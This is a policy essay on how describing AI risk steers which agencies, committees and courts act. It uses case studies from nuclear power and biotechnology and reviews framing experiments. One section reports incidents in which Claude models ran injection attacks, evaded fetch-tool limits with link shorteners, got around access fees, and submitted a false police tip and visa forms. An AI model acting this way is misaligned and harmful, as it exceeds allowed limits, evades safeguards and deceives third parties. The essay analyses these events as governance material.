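# How the framing of AI risk decides which institutions act and which policy tools they use

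## How describing a risk can assign it to an agency

The United States has no single regulator for artificial intelligence (AI). Agencies, legislative committees and courts deal with AI largely through powers they already held for other purposes, each covering a particular kind of problem, such as deceptive selling, computer break-ins or the export of sensitive goods. Before officials can act on an AI risk, someone has to say what kind of problem it is, and the same risk often fits several kinds.

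State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer from the Institute for Law & AI. The bills covered problems as different as deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video of real people), biased decisions by software, and AI systems that act outside human control. Curl and Rozenshtein sort the harms into six groups, which they concede overlap: misinformation, bias, privacy and surveillance, economic harm from automation, security threats and psychological harm. Algorithmic pricing, in which a company uses AI to charge customers different prices for the same product, can be a privacy harm because of the data it needs, an economic harm because of the prices, and a bias harm if the higher prices fall on people of one race or religion. The primer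 advises policymakers to name the harm as exactly as they can. That is sensible, but when a practice belongs to three groups at once, policymakers have to choose which harm to name, and this may decide who deals with it.

A *frame* is a description of a problem that picks out its cause, its victims and the kind of remedy that seems to fit. A *venue* is an institution with authority to decide an issue, such as an agency, a legislative committee or a court, and its *jurisdiction* is the range of subjects on which it may act. When a venue acts, it uses a *policy instrument*, such as a disclosure duty, a licence, a fine, an export control or an audit. Agencies can seldom choose their instruments freely, and a statute usually sets a *legal condition* that must be met before an agency may act at all.

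*Frontier models* are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier oversight* means rules or powers aimed at severe risks from these models, such as testing, audits, incident reports and authority to stop a release. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, describes how California, New York and Illinois have enacted parts of this oversight through laws that rely on transparency, written safety frameworks and incident reporting. Passing such laws takes *political capital*, the limited votes, legislative time, money, staff and public attention that supporters can devote to a measure.

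### The website incidents of October 2026

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on things Claude had done on real websites without anyone at the company intending them. The report covered evaluations, which are tests of a model's behaviour, and use of Claude inside the company. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies.

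Anthropic sorted the actions into four categories, and The Hacker News, in *Anthropic Cuts Live Internet Access for Internal AI Tests* (2026), matched them to particular models:

- Claude Mythos Preview ran commands on a university's server by exploiting injection flaws, which let a visitor pass commands to a site through fields meant for ordinary input. Its own tools were limited, or an outside service it needed was unavailable.
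- Claude Haiku 4.5 and a research model submitted sensitive forms on live sites. Their instructions were ambiguous, or a faulty test set-up kept them from working with dummy forms.
- Claude Mythos 5 got around a token or a fee to reach data, in some cases public data held by a state agency.
- Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5 used link-shortening services to evade limits on their tool for fetching web pages. Those limits existed to prevent actions such as injection attacks.

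In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 opened a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide on 18 July and submitted a false tip, claiming to "recall seeing someone matching the description". Its instructions forbade it to enter personal data, create accounts, make purchases or submit anything destructive. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and notified the police on 7 October, as CBS News reported in *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The tip had already been flagged as spam. The police objected mainly to the delay, which they called "unacceptable".

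In *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) cite a State Department official who said that an Anthropic model had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and the official said that nobody had compromised or hacked its systems.

People described these events in very different words. Anthropic wrote of "unintended model actions" with "minimal real-world impact", and filed the report under alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. The headline of Moon (2026) was *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. A White House task force spoke of "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Each description fits some of the events better than others. For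 example, "attempted break-in" is a fair name for an injection attack but not for filling in a public visa form.

### Four questions for comparing frames

The table compares four ways of describing the October incidents. For each, it shows who acts, what legal condition must hold before they may act, what remedy follows, and whether that remedy can apply before the developer releases the model. The timing matters because much of frontier oversight aims to find dangerous behaviour while a developer can still hold a model back.

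| Description | Who acts | Legal condition | Remedy | Reach before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading claim to customers | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | An unfair or deceptive practice in commerce (FTC Act, section 5) | Order to stop, court injunction, fines mainly for breaking an earlier order or rule | Little: a deception case needs a claim to customers, though an order can bind later products |
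| Unauthorised computer access | Department of Justice; injured owners can also sue | Intentional access without authorisation, or beyond it (Computer Fraud and Abuse Act) | Prosecution, damages | Covers acts during testing, but gives no general power over release |
| Threat to government networks | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | A known or reasonably suspected threat to a federal agency's information security (Federal Information Security Modernization Act) | Directive telling civilian agencies to patch, block or disconnect | None: the directive binds agencies, not AI developers |
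| Flaw in a frontier model | California's Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | A "critical safety incident", or a breach of the developer's other duties (Senate Bill 53) | Incident report, civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | Developer must publish a transparency report by the time of release; no power to stop it |

It is awkward to treat the incidents as a consumer-protection problem, because they happened in Anthropic's own tests and internal work and involved no customers. To bring a deception case, the FTC would need to show that Anthropic had told buyers something about Claude that the incidents proved misleading and that mattered to their decisions. That case would be about the sales claim, which a company can sometimes fix by rewriting it, without changing the model. Section 5 also covers unfair practices, but unfairness requires substantial injury that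 consumers could not reasonably avoid, and that injury is hard to find in a visa application that nobody processed. Even so, the FTC confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic in a consumer-protection inquiry.

Computer-crime law fits some of the incidents better than others. Running commands on a university's server through an injection flaw looks like the conduct Congress had in mind. Using the visa form does not, because it was open to the public, and the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people exceed their authorised access only when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them. The statute also requires intentional access, so a prosecutor would have to show that a person or company intended it, and Anthropic says nobody there meant any of this to happen. Intent would also be an obstacle under the separate law on false statements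 to the federal government, which might seem to suit the visa forms better, because that offence requires a knowing and wilful falsehood.

Federal officials publicly adopted the network-security frame, but the agency in the table was not the one that acted. On 4 October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA, the civilian government's main cybersecurity agency, was not part of the force. The co-chairs were the FTC's chair, the director of the federal personnel office and an undersecretary from the Pentagon. Five days after the announcement, the force told every AI company to disclose incidents involving its models immediately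 and to repair the harm, calling this "a critical national security obligation". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described the move as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

It is much less clear what legal condition the force had met. In its statement, the force cited the government's responsibility to protect its systems and a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI companies, but no statute. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the September agreement between Trump and six companies, on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as voluntary. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that at the agreement's launch the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The force called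 its demands "not optional", but Curi and colleagues noted that it left penalties and enforcement unclear. So the frame did not lead officials to the existing statute on network security. Instead, it accompanied a new body and a demand of uncertain legal force.

The order of events also makes it at least as natural to say that the institution determined the frame as that the frame determined which institution acted. The force existed before Anthropic's disclosure, and Anthropic itself had briefed the White House. When a body with a security mandate heard of the incidents, it described them as a security matter.

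The remaining description, a flaw in a frontier model, is the closest to Anthropic's own. Federal policy here had rested on voluntary frameworks, so the nearest legal fit is a state law such as California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025. As enacted, SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, which it defines narrowly. These include death or injury caused by loss of control over a frontier model, or by tampering with or theft of its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage in one incident. A model that deceives its developer to escape controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher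 catastrophic risk. A homicide tip that ended up marked as spam falls far short of this definition. The link-shortening trick comes closer because Claude was evading a control, but someone would still have to connect it with catastrophic risk.

The same gap had appeared in California before, when the Act did not cover a hack involving OpenAI, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing the Act. The state is still deciding how to implement it. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) expect the state's choices to affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

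It is also uncertain how far the fault lay in a frontier model. Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrote the false tip, is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and misconfigured test environments contributed to some of the form submissions. Anthropic had worked on both kinds of cause after earlier incidents. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to probe or escape its test environment, and a search for misconfigurations in those environments. A legislator who blames the model will think of testing it before release, while one who blames the test environment will think of security standards for laboratories, which would apply earlier. These incidents happened in testing and internal use, so a check performed only at release would have missed them.

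### Two claims to test

The October incidents illustrate a general claim, here called the *steering claim*, that the way people describe an AI risk changes which institution acts on it and which policy tool that institution uses. A weak version is close to trivial, since an agency must fit a problem into its jurisdiction before it can act. The interesting version is causal and holds that a different description of the same facts would have brought in a different institution or tool. The main rival explanation is that officials with power, interest and an open mandate act first and find the description afterwards.

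According to the *crowding-out claim*, the many AI measures that address a single harm use up political capital that frontier oversight would need. Examples include age verification, which requires a service to check a user's age before giving access, and watermarking mandates, which require developers to place a signal in AI-generated content so that software can later recognise its origin. Such measures might equally build political capital, by giving legislators practice with the subject and bringing together a coalition that later wants further measures. The steering claim, if true, does not make crowding out more likely. If a child-safety frame sends one bill to one committee and a security frame sends another bill elsewhere, the two may hardly compete until they reach the full chamber.

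Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of these claims. Theories of the policy process offer a mechanism and some idea of where to look for it, but cannot show how often or how strongly it operates. Researchers can isolate the effect on opinion by giving randomly chosen groups different descriptions of one risk, or by telling only some people about a rival measure. But the subjects of these experiments are usually members of the public, who have no jurisdiction or legislative calendar to manage. Bills and committee referrals record what real institutions did, but it is harder to infer from them that a bill's wording caused its referral, because the sponsor may have chosen the wording to reach a particular committee. Case reports can supply the sequence of events and sometimes the motives, as with the task force that predated the disclosure, but reporters and scholars pick cases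 that stand out. Crowding out is harder to settle with any of this evidence, because it depends on a comparison with a frontier law that might have passed but did not.

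## Theory and earlier technologies: why a problem definition selects an institution

The idea that a problem's description determines who deals with it is older than AI policy. Political scientists have studied it since the 1980s, and much of their evidence comes from earlier technologies such as nuclear reactors, pesticides and genetically modified crops. Together, their work describes four steps. Someone names a cause, and a shared picture of the issue forms around it. That picture makes the issue look like the business of a particular institution, which then applies the tools it knows to the groups it usually deals with. No single author proposed the whole sequence, and any step can fail to lead to the next.

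### From a cause to a remedy

Deborah Stone, a political scientist, argued in 1989 that a bad situation becomes a political problem once people tell a *causal story* about it, an account of what caused the harm and who is responsible. *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter, lists Stone's four kinds of cause as accidental, intentional, mechanical and inadvertent. Nobody is to blame for an accidental cause, such as a flood. An intentional cause involves someone who knowingly did harm. With a mechanical cause, a person's will is carried out by a machine or by other people under orders. With an inadvertent cause, someone acted on purpose but did not foresee the damage, often through carelessness.

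The false homicide tip that Claude submitted in July 2026 fits several of these categories. If it is treated as an accident, little more is needed than a better spam filter at the police department. If it is treated as inadvertent harm, the fault is careless testing, and the remedy is to impose duties on laboratories. If it is treated as a mechanical cause, the company is answerable for whatever its software does on its instructions. *Punctuated Equilibrium* (Cairney, 2011) gives older examples in which blame shifted before policy did. Researchers moved the blame for road deaths from careless drivers to car makers, and for workplace injuries from workers to employers. Traffic police can deal with careless drivers, but fixing badly designed cars requires an institution with power over manufacturers.

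When one causal story wins, it becomes part of the *policy image*, the prevailing frame of an issue among policymakers and the public. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones made the policy image central to their theory of punctuated equilibrium because it explains why policy tends to stay still for decades and then change quickly. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) describes an image as a mixture of facts and emotional appeals. When almost everyone accepts an image that favours the existing policy, a small group of officials and interest groups can run the issue with little interference, which the theory calls a policy monopoly. These insiders benefit if the subject looks dull or technical. Once a rival image spreads, officials elsewhere begin to feel that the issue is theirs too.

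People who lose in one venue therefore have a reason to look for another where their image of the issue will be better received, a practice called *venue shopping*. Tobacco, for example, had an economic image early in the twentieth century, and Congress left it largely to the agriculture committees. After the surgeon general's 1964 report established its image as a health problem, health committees came to hold more hearings on it than agriculture committees. More generally, Cairney writes that an economic image leads governments to support the industry, while a health image leads them to restrict it.

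The last link concerns whom a policy rewards or punishes. Anne Schneider and Helen Ingram argued in 1993 that officials treat groups according to their power and reputation. Powerful, admired groups tend to get benefits, while weak, disliked ones tend to get punishment. Groups that are pitied but have little power, such as children, often get sympathy and symbolic measures with little funding. Powerful groups with a bad reputation may face burdens that are lighter than they sound. An AI developer can fall into more than one of these categories. Officials may see it as a national champion that deserves help when a hearing is about competition with China, and as a big company that deserves a fine when the hearing is about children's chatbots.

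All four links are plausible, but it is much harder to show that a description has a causal effect. In a review of research on ideas and policy, Campbell (2002) wrote that scholars still needed to specify more clearly how ideas affect policymaking.

### How Congress turns a subject into jurisdiction

Legislatures assign subjects to venues by written rules, so this link is easier to observe than the others. Rule X of the US House of Representatives lists the subjects that belong to each standing committee. Most of the list comes from nineteenth- and twentieth-century precedents that Congress codified in 1946, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Jurisdiction and Referral* (2014).

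When a member introduces a bill in the House, the Speaker refers it to committee, though in practice the House Parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, makes the day-to-day decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the House* (2020) explains that each committee with jurisdiction over any of the bill's provisions should, as far as possible, have a chance to consider it. The Speaker names a primary committee for the main subject and can send the bill to others, either at the same time or after the primary committee has reported. Before 1975 the House had no formal way to send a bill to more than one committee.

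The report's example is roads. A bill to build them goes to the Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, annual spending on them goes to Appropriations, and the use of general tax revenue goes to Ways and Means. Vehicle safety goes to Energy and Commerce because the House treats it as consumer protection. A drafter can therefore bring in a committee by adding a clause, or avoid a committee by omitting one.

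The Senate usually refers a bill to only one committee, the one whose subject predominates in the bill. Sending it to several requires unanimous consent or a joint motion by the two party leaders. The main description of a bill should therefore matter more in the Senate than in the House. A bill on AI and children that also touches on national security could reach two House committees but would probably reach only one in the Senate.

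David King's book *Turf Wars* (1997) explains how these decisions accumulate. King distinguished statutory jurisdiction, which the chamber's rules spell out, from common-law jurisdiction, which grows out of precedents. The parliamentarian follows earlier referrals, so the first bills on a new subject are the most important. Ambitious committee chairs therefore hold hearings on a subject that nobody owns yet, acquire some expertise, and draft bills that connect it to something they already control. King argues that when the House later rewrites its jurisdictional rules, it mostly ratifies what committees have already won this way.

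Even a mistaken referral can set a precedent. If the House sends a bill to the wrong committee and nobody corrects the error, the referral gives that committee jurisdiction. Schneider (2008) notes in *House Committee Jurisdiction and Referral* that if the bill becomes law, amendments to it will normally go to the same committee, unless they introduce new subject matter. An early frame can therefore keep sending bills to the same committee after legislators' concerns have changed. For example, if the first bill on AI chatbots goes to a commerce committee as consumer protection, later bills of that type will tend to go there too.

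Still, the rules leave room for dispute, and committees fight over jurisdiction. The Congressional Research Service's *Resolving House Committee Jurisdictional Disputes* quotes a chairman who said that "nobody in this institution gives up jurisdiction they believe is rightfully theirs." According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Jurisdiction and Referral*, the parliamentarian and the Speaker may also consider which committee the sponsor sits on when they refer a bill. So if a member of the Armed Services Committee writes a bill on AI, the sponsor's seat may explain both the bill's military wording and its referral.

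### Risk and security as frames

Some frames bring a whole style of regulation with them, and Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, argues in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) that "risk" is one of them. Kaminski observes that lawmakers in the United States and Europe have converged on risk regulation for AI, including in the draft of the EU's AI Act. Risk regulation usually relies on impact assessments, audits, testing and plans to reduce harm. Lawmakers could have described the same harms as injuries or violations of rights, and used bans or class actions instead.

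According to Kaminski, risk regulation brings "policy baggage" from the fields where it developed. Regulators who use it generally assume that people will use the technology and try to fix it, so they tend not to ask whether it should be used at all. Risk regulation works best on quantifiable harms and can make a political choice look like a technical one. It also seldom compensates injured people, and the light version common in AI policy lacks the feedback that courts provide when those people sue. Most frontier oversight is risk regulation. Testing, audits and incident reports are based on the assumption that developers will keep building the models, though authority to stop a release goes further.

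Kaminski also shows that the word "risk" leaves much open. The article identifies at least four models of risk regulation. One is the heavily quantitative regulation that US agencies developed from the 1960s to the 1980s. A second, found in the National Environmental Policy Act, uses impact statements for democratic oversight. A third, from Britain, distributes regulators' effort according to the size of the risk. A fourth is the internal risk management that the US standards institute NIST recommends to organisations. A law requiring impact statements let opponents take the nuclear regulator to court, while NIST's guidance for AI is voluntary. So the frame may narrow the choice of instrument without settling it. Kaminski relies on legal analysis, which can establish what the tools have in common but not that lawmakers would have chosen others under another name.

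Baumgartner and Jones describe issues moving between venues that each have their own procedures, but framing an issue as a security threat can take it out of ordinary procedure altogether, usually towards the executive. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out this *securitisation theory* in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, a speaker presents something as a threat to the survival of a state, a people or something else of great value, and claims that the threat justifies measures outside normal politics. If the audience accepts this, the issue becomes a security issue, whether or not the danger is real. If it does not, the speaker has made only a "securitising move".

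The White House task force's demand for incident reports in October 2026 looks like a securitising move, since it appealed to national security without citing a statute. Whether the move succeeds depends on whether companies, Congress and the courts treat the demand as binding. The theory is weak here because it offers little guidance on which audience counts or how to tell that it has agreed. It also tends to attribute to the words effects that may come from the speaker's power, such as a president's existing command of security agencies, which a think tank using the same words lacks.

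### Nuclear power: image and venues change together

In 1945, senators worried that the choice of committee for an atomic energy bill would affect how people saw the technology. The Truman administration backed a bill, written by the War Department, that would have kept atomic energy under military influence. The House sent it to the Committee on Military Affairs. Several senators opposed doing the same in the Senate because it would suggest that "atomic energy is to be used only as a war instrument", according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004). The Senate instead created a special committee under Brien McMahon, whose bill became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act set up a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had members from both chambers and exclusive jurisdiction over nuclear bills.

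Civilian control did not immediately give atomic energy a civilian image. The 1946 Act stressed weapons and secrecy and created a virtual government monopoly, according to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The White House had turned against the War Department's bill mainly because it limited the president's power to dismiss the commissioners. So a struggle over power explains some of what might look like the effect of framing.

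Congress opened the nuclear industry to private companies in 1954, and the industry's image soon changed. By 1955 Americans expected electricity "too cheap to meter" (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991, *The Politics of Disequilibrium*). The Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote and regulate nuclear power. Together with the electric utilities and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, it formed a textbook policy monopoly, which Benson (2022) calls the uranium triangle in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*.

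Opponents began to break it up in the late 1960s by presenting nuclear power as dangerous and environmentally damaging. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 gave them grounds to sue by requiring federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions. In 1971 local opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland won a ruling that the AEC had to write its own environmental impact statement and consider more than radiation. Reactor licensing then stopped for 18 months. A court would have been reluctant to overrule the AEC's engineers on whether a reactor was safe, but it could easily see that the agency had not done a study the statute required. Describing the problem as environmental therefore produced a remedy, the impact statement, that safety arguments alone had not.

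Other venues followed. In 1972 the AEC opened hearings on emergency cooling systems that ran for 18 months and produced more than 20,000 pages of testimony. The AEC then applied its new criteria to reactors that already had licences, which was rare for a major requirement. Congress broke up the AEC and gave its regulatory work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in 1975. In 1977 Congress abolished the Joint Committee and divided its jurisdiction among committees less friendly to the industry.

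All this happened before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and before most of the public had turned against nuclear power. The Wilson Quarterly's *Nuclear Power in America* reports that a poll just before the accident found 53% in favour of more plants and 29% against. A new image of nuclear power among activists, journalists and some officials was apparently enough to change the venues. This counts against any version of the theory in which public opinion must change first.

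In Benson's licensing records, construction permits issued before the Calvert Cliffs ruling took 14 months on average. Applications pending when the court ruled took 40 months, and later ones took 33. Review times were already climbing in the late 1960s, so the ruling cannot explain all of the increase, and Benson says the data do not establish causes. An earlier study by Linda Cohen, which Benson summarises, found that officials rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections to construction permits. Yet hearings with objections about accidents lasted about 11 months longer, and those with objections about environmental statements lasted about 6 months longer. Opponents got more scrutiny in the new venue, even though they rarely won the argument. Cohen thought the delays came mainly from the regulators' own uncertainty about safety, not from obstruction.

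By the 1980s, high interest rates, lower forecasts of electricity demand and construction costs far over budget were also leading utilities to abandon reactors. These problems had little to do with how anyone described the industry, so it would be a mistake to attribute those cancellations to its new image.

In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. Federal law reserved the regulation of radiation safety to federal officials, so a ban on safety grounds would have failed under *preemption*, the displacement of state law by federal law. California defended its law on economic grounds, arguing that plants with nowhere to put their waste might have to close and leave customers with the cost. In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld the law and declined to investigate the state's true motive. The moratorium survived because the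 state described the problem as economic, though California may have wanted the moratorium first and found that description afterwards.

Researchers have tested the theory elsewhere with mixed results. *Nuclear Energy* (2006), a working paper on the rise and fall of Britain's nuclear industry, found some support for the idea that image and venue interact, but also weaknesses. *Point Predictions and the Punctuated Equilibrium Theory* linked decisive changes in US nuclear budgets to attention from Congress and the president. That fits the theory, though attention is different from a frame.

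### Biotechnology: old statutes for a new product

Unlike nuclear power, biotechnology in the United States did not get its own agency or statute. In 1986 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided responsibility for modified organisms among existing agencies. The Food and Drug Administration took food and medicines, the Environmental Protection Agency took pesticides and certain microbes, and the Department of Agriculture took plants. The division was based on the idea that a modified organism is a product like any other, so officials should judge it more by what it is and does than by how it was made.

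Sheila Jasanoff compared how different countries framed biotechnology in *Designs on Nature* (2005) and earlier work. American officials treated it mainly as a set of products. British officials treated genetic modification as a process that needed watching in its own right, and governed it through expert committees and special rules on environmental release. In Germany it became a political programme, a matter of how the state should steer a whole technology, so parliament held an inquiry and passed a Genetic Engineering Act in 1990. In each country the frame and the venue match, as the steering claim predicts. But Jasanoff traced both to national political culture. If she is right, the frame may not have caused the choice of venue.

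Adam Sheingate's *Structure and Opportunity* (2006) used biotechnology to study how committee jurisdictions affect what Congress pays attention to. Biotechnology touched farming, medicine, patents and the environment, so several committees had some claim to it. A new subject like this gives legislators a chance to define it, but existing jurisdictions affect which legislators get that chance.

The weakness of the 1986 arrangement became obvious in 2011, when the Scotts Miracle-Gro Company had developed a Kentucky bluegrass for lawns that tolerated the weedkiller glyphosate. Critics feared that the grass would spread and prove hard to kill. The Department of Agriculture's plant inspectors regulated modified plants mainly through their power over plant pests, which are organisms that injure plants. This had worked because most developers inserted genes with a bacterium that causes plant disease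 or used DNA from plant viruses. Either method brought the finished plant under the rules, even if nobody thought it was a pest.

Scotts shot DNA into its bluegrass with a gene gun and took that DNA from plants that were not pests. In July 2011 the department agreed that the bluegrass fell outside its plant-pest rules, so the company could grow it without a permit. An earlier Scotts grass with the same tolerance, a creeping bentgrass, contained plant-pest DNA, so its trials needed permits. After it spread in Oregon, Scotts agreed in 2007 to pay a civil penalty of $500,000. The two grasses raised much the same worry, but the department treated them differently because of where some of their DNA came from, which had little to do with that worry.

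Agencies that extend an old power to a new technology run this risk whenever the legal condition for using that power only happens to coincide with the danger. California's SB 53 has a similar weakness. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a developer who reached the same capabilities with less computing would not be covered.

However, jurisdiction does not fully explain the bluegrass case. The department also had statutory power over noxious weeds, a frame that fit the critics' fears much better, but it refused when they asked it to use that power.

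### Whether institutions choose the frame

That refusal points to the main objection to the steering claim, which is that the causation can run the other way. John Kingdon gave the classic account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described policymaking as three largely independent streams. In one, people notice problems. In another, specialists refine proposals, often for years before anyone powerful is interested. The third is politics, which includes elections, interest groups and public moods. Occasionally a window of opportunity opens, and a *policy entrepreneur*, someone willing to invest effort in a favoured proposal, joins the streams.

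On this account, many solutions exist before the problems they are supposed to solve. Kingdon's example was federal support for urban mass transit, which its advocates presented first as an answer to traffic congestion, then to air pollution, and then to the energy crisis of the 1970s. If AI policy works like this, a senator who has long wanted age checks online will describe AI as a danger to children, and one who favours export controls will describe it as a security threat. In that case, a researcher who looked only at the finished bills would find a strong correlation between frame and policy tool, and would wrongly conclude that the frame determined the choice of tool.

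Institutions can do the same thing. King's committee chairs look for subjects they can describe as their own. Agencies may also interpret a new subject through their existing habits. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) coded 63 federal documents on AI strategy from 2016 to 2020. Many included favorable language about ethics, but far fewer turned it into specific policy. Even trust in AI was often treated as a way to get consumers to adopt it. Schiff's preliminary explanation is partly that agencies in particular sectors interpreted ethical questions through their traditional norms and instruments, which would mean that the institutions shaped how the problem was framed.

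Baumgartner and Jones would accept much of this. They also argue that powerful industries build institutions to support them, and they expect image and venue to keep changing each other. That is probably true, but it is hard to refute because almost any order of events can fit it. Their best-known quantitative evidence is good evidence that policy moves in bursts, but it doesn't show whether a new description triggered the bursts. Cairney reports that among roughly 3,300 annual changes in US budget categories, 75 were increases of more than 160%, where a normal distribution would produce perhaps 15 to 20 outliers in all.

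Checking whether the description or the institution's interest came first is useful but not decisive, because people plan ahead. A sponsor who hopes to reach the commerce committee will talk about consumers from the first day. Cases where one side changed for unrelated reasons would be more informative. Suppose a new House majority merges two committees to save money, and AI bills that used to go to one now go to the other. If sponsors then start describing AI in the new committee's terms, the venue is shaping the frame. Now suppose an accident changes how people talk about AI while the committee rules stay the same. If the same sponsors then write bills with different tools and those bills reach a different committee, the frame is shaping the choice of tools and venue. If they instead reuse last year's bill with a new preamble, they are attaching an existing solution to a new problem, as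 Kingdon argues.

The strongest evidence would be a case in which a frame brought in an institution that had not sought the issue and led it to use a tool nobody had been promoting. Calvert Cliffs comes fairly close, because a court cannot seek out cases and the AEC did not want the ruling. But the plaintiffs chose a statute that suited a court, and Congress had already written the impact statement into it. Applying the test to AI would require dated drafts, letters and early hearing records, because the finished bill preserves only the winning description of the problem.

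## Controlled experiments on framing and on support for competing measures

In the historical cases, the people who described a problem usually had plans of their own. Experiments avoid this difficulty because researchers write the descriptions themselves and hand them out at random. But researchers can't randomly assign bills to committees, so they have to use outcomes they can collect quickly, such as clicks, ratings and petition signatures.

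### What gets legislators' attention

The AI experiment that came closest to a working legislature took place in late 2021, when Schiff and Schiff and a leading AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, 2023). There were six versions of the email. Each contained a story, expert information, or, for the control group, background on the think tank, and each stressed either technological competition or ethics. The competition story was about rivalry with China, and the ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Schiff and Schiff recorded which offices clicked on the links and which registered for or attended a webinar on AI for legislators.

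Stories raised engagement by 34% over the control emails, and expert information by 28%. These increases are relative, so if 3 offices in 100 had responded to the control email, a 34% increase would mean about 4 in 100. Legislators engaged as much with the ethical emails as with the economic ones. Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*, add that this was true regardless of party.

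Equal totals are weaker evidence against the steering claim than they first appear, because they could hide a difference in who responded. Suppose the emails about competition appealed mostly to members of commerce committees, and the emails about ethics to members of judiciary committees. The frame would then have influenced which committee took up the subject, even though total engagement was the same. Sorting the clicks by committee would test this.

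Getting legislators' attention also doesn't guarantee their support. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* that stories can undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies. A story about a wrongful arrest might get a legislator to open an email about facial recognition without increasing their support for regulating it.

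Offices in states with little experience of AI policy responded more, and in 2021 most states had little. After the many state AI bills of 2025, fewer legislators are new to the subject, so a similar email might have less effect today. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) also reports a separate survey of 129 state legislators, which measured their views directly.

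### What the public wants done

In experiments on the public, researchers can ask about policy at more length, but many of these experiments compare different harms. People who want one remedy for job losses and another for autonomous weapons may be responding sensibly to two different problems. The steering claim is about different descriptions of the same facts, so a direct test would be to describe one event, such as the false homicide tip, to some people as fraud and to others as a flaw in a frontier model, and ask both groups who should deal with it.

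Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, asked about two policy tools separately. They divided 2,142 people in the United States into five groups. Two groups read that AI can save energy, two read about how much energy it uses, and the control group read nothing. They attributed each text to either a scientist or a journalist, but the attribution made almost no difference.

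The texts changed beliefs much more than opinions on regulation. On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative texts lowered people's belief that AI would be good for the environment by 29 points, and the positive texts raised it by 21. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies averaged about 42 points in the control group. The negative texts raised this support by 5.4 points and the positive texts lowered it by 4.2, but the latter change was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

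Support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling systems, by contrast, rose by 15.4 points after the positive texts. It fell by 6.3 points after the negative ones, though the fall was not significant without the control variables. The texts therefore changed how attractive a subsidy looked compared with a restriction, roughly as one would expect from Cairney's distinction between economic and health images.

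However, this result has a simpler explanation. The positive text was largely about saving energy in buildings, which was also the purpose of the subsidy, an overlap that Brodeur and colleagues suggest. The two texts also gave readers different facts, and someone who has just learned that AI can cut heating bills has a new reason to subsidise it, regardless of the framing.

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes an older experiment that also measured support for a specific tool. It tested messages about an AI arms race with China. Most did little to change people's preferences, but among people who read one of them, agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI fell by 27%. These people were also more likely to see military investment and cooperation with China as incompatible. Messages about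 an arms race don't seem to automatically create demand for weapons, and can even reduce it.

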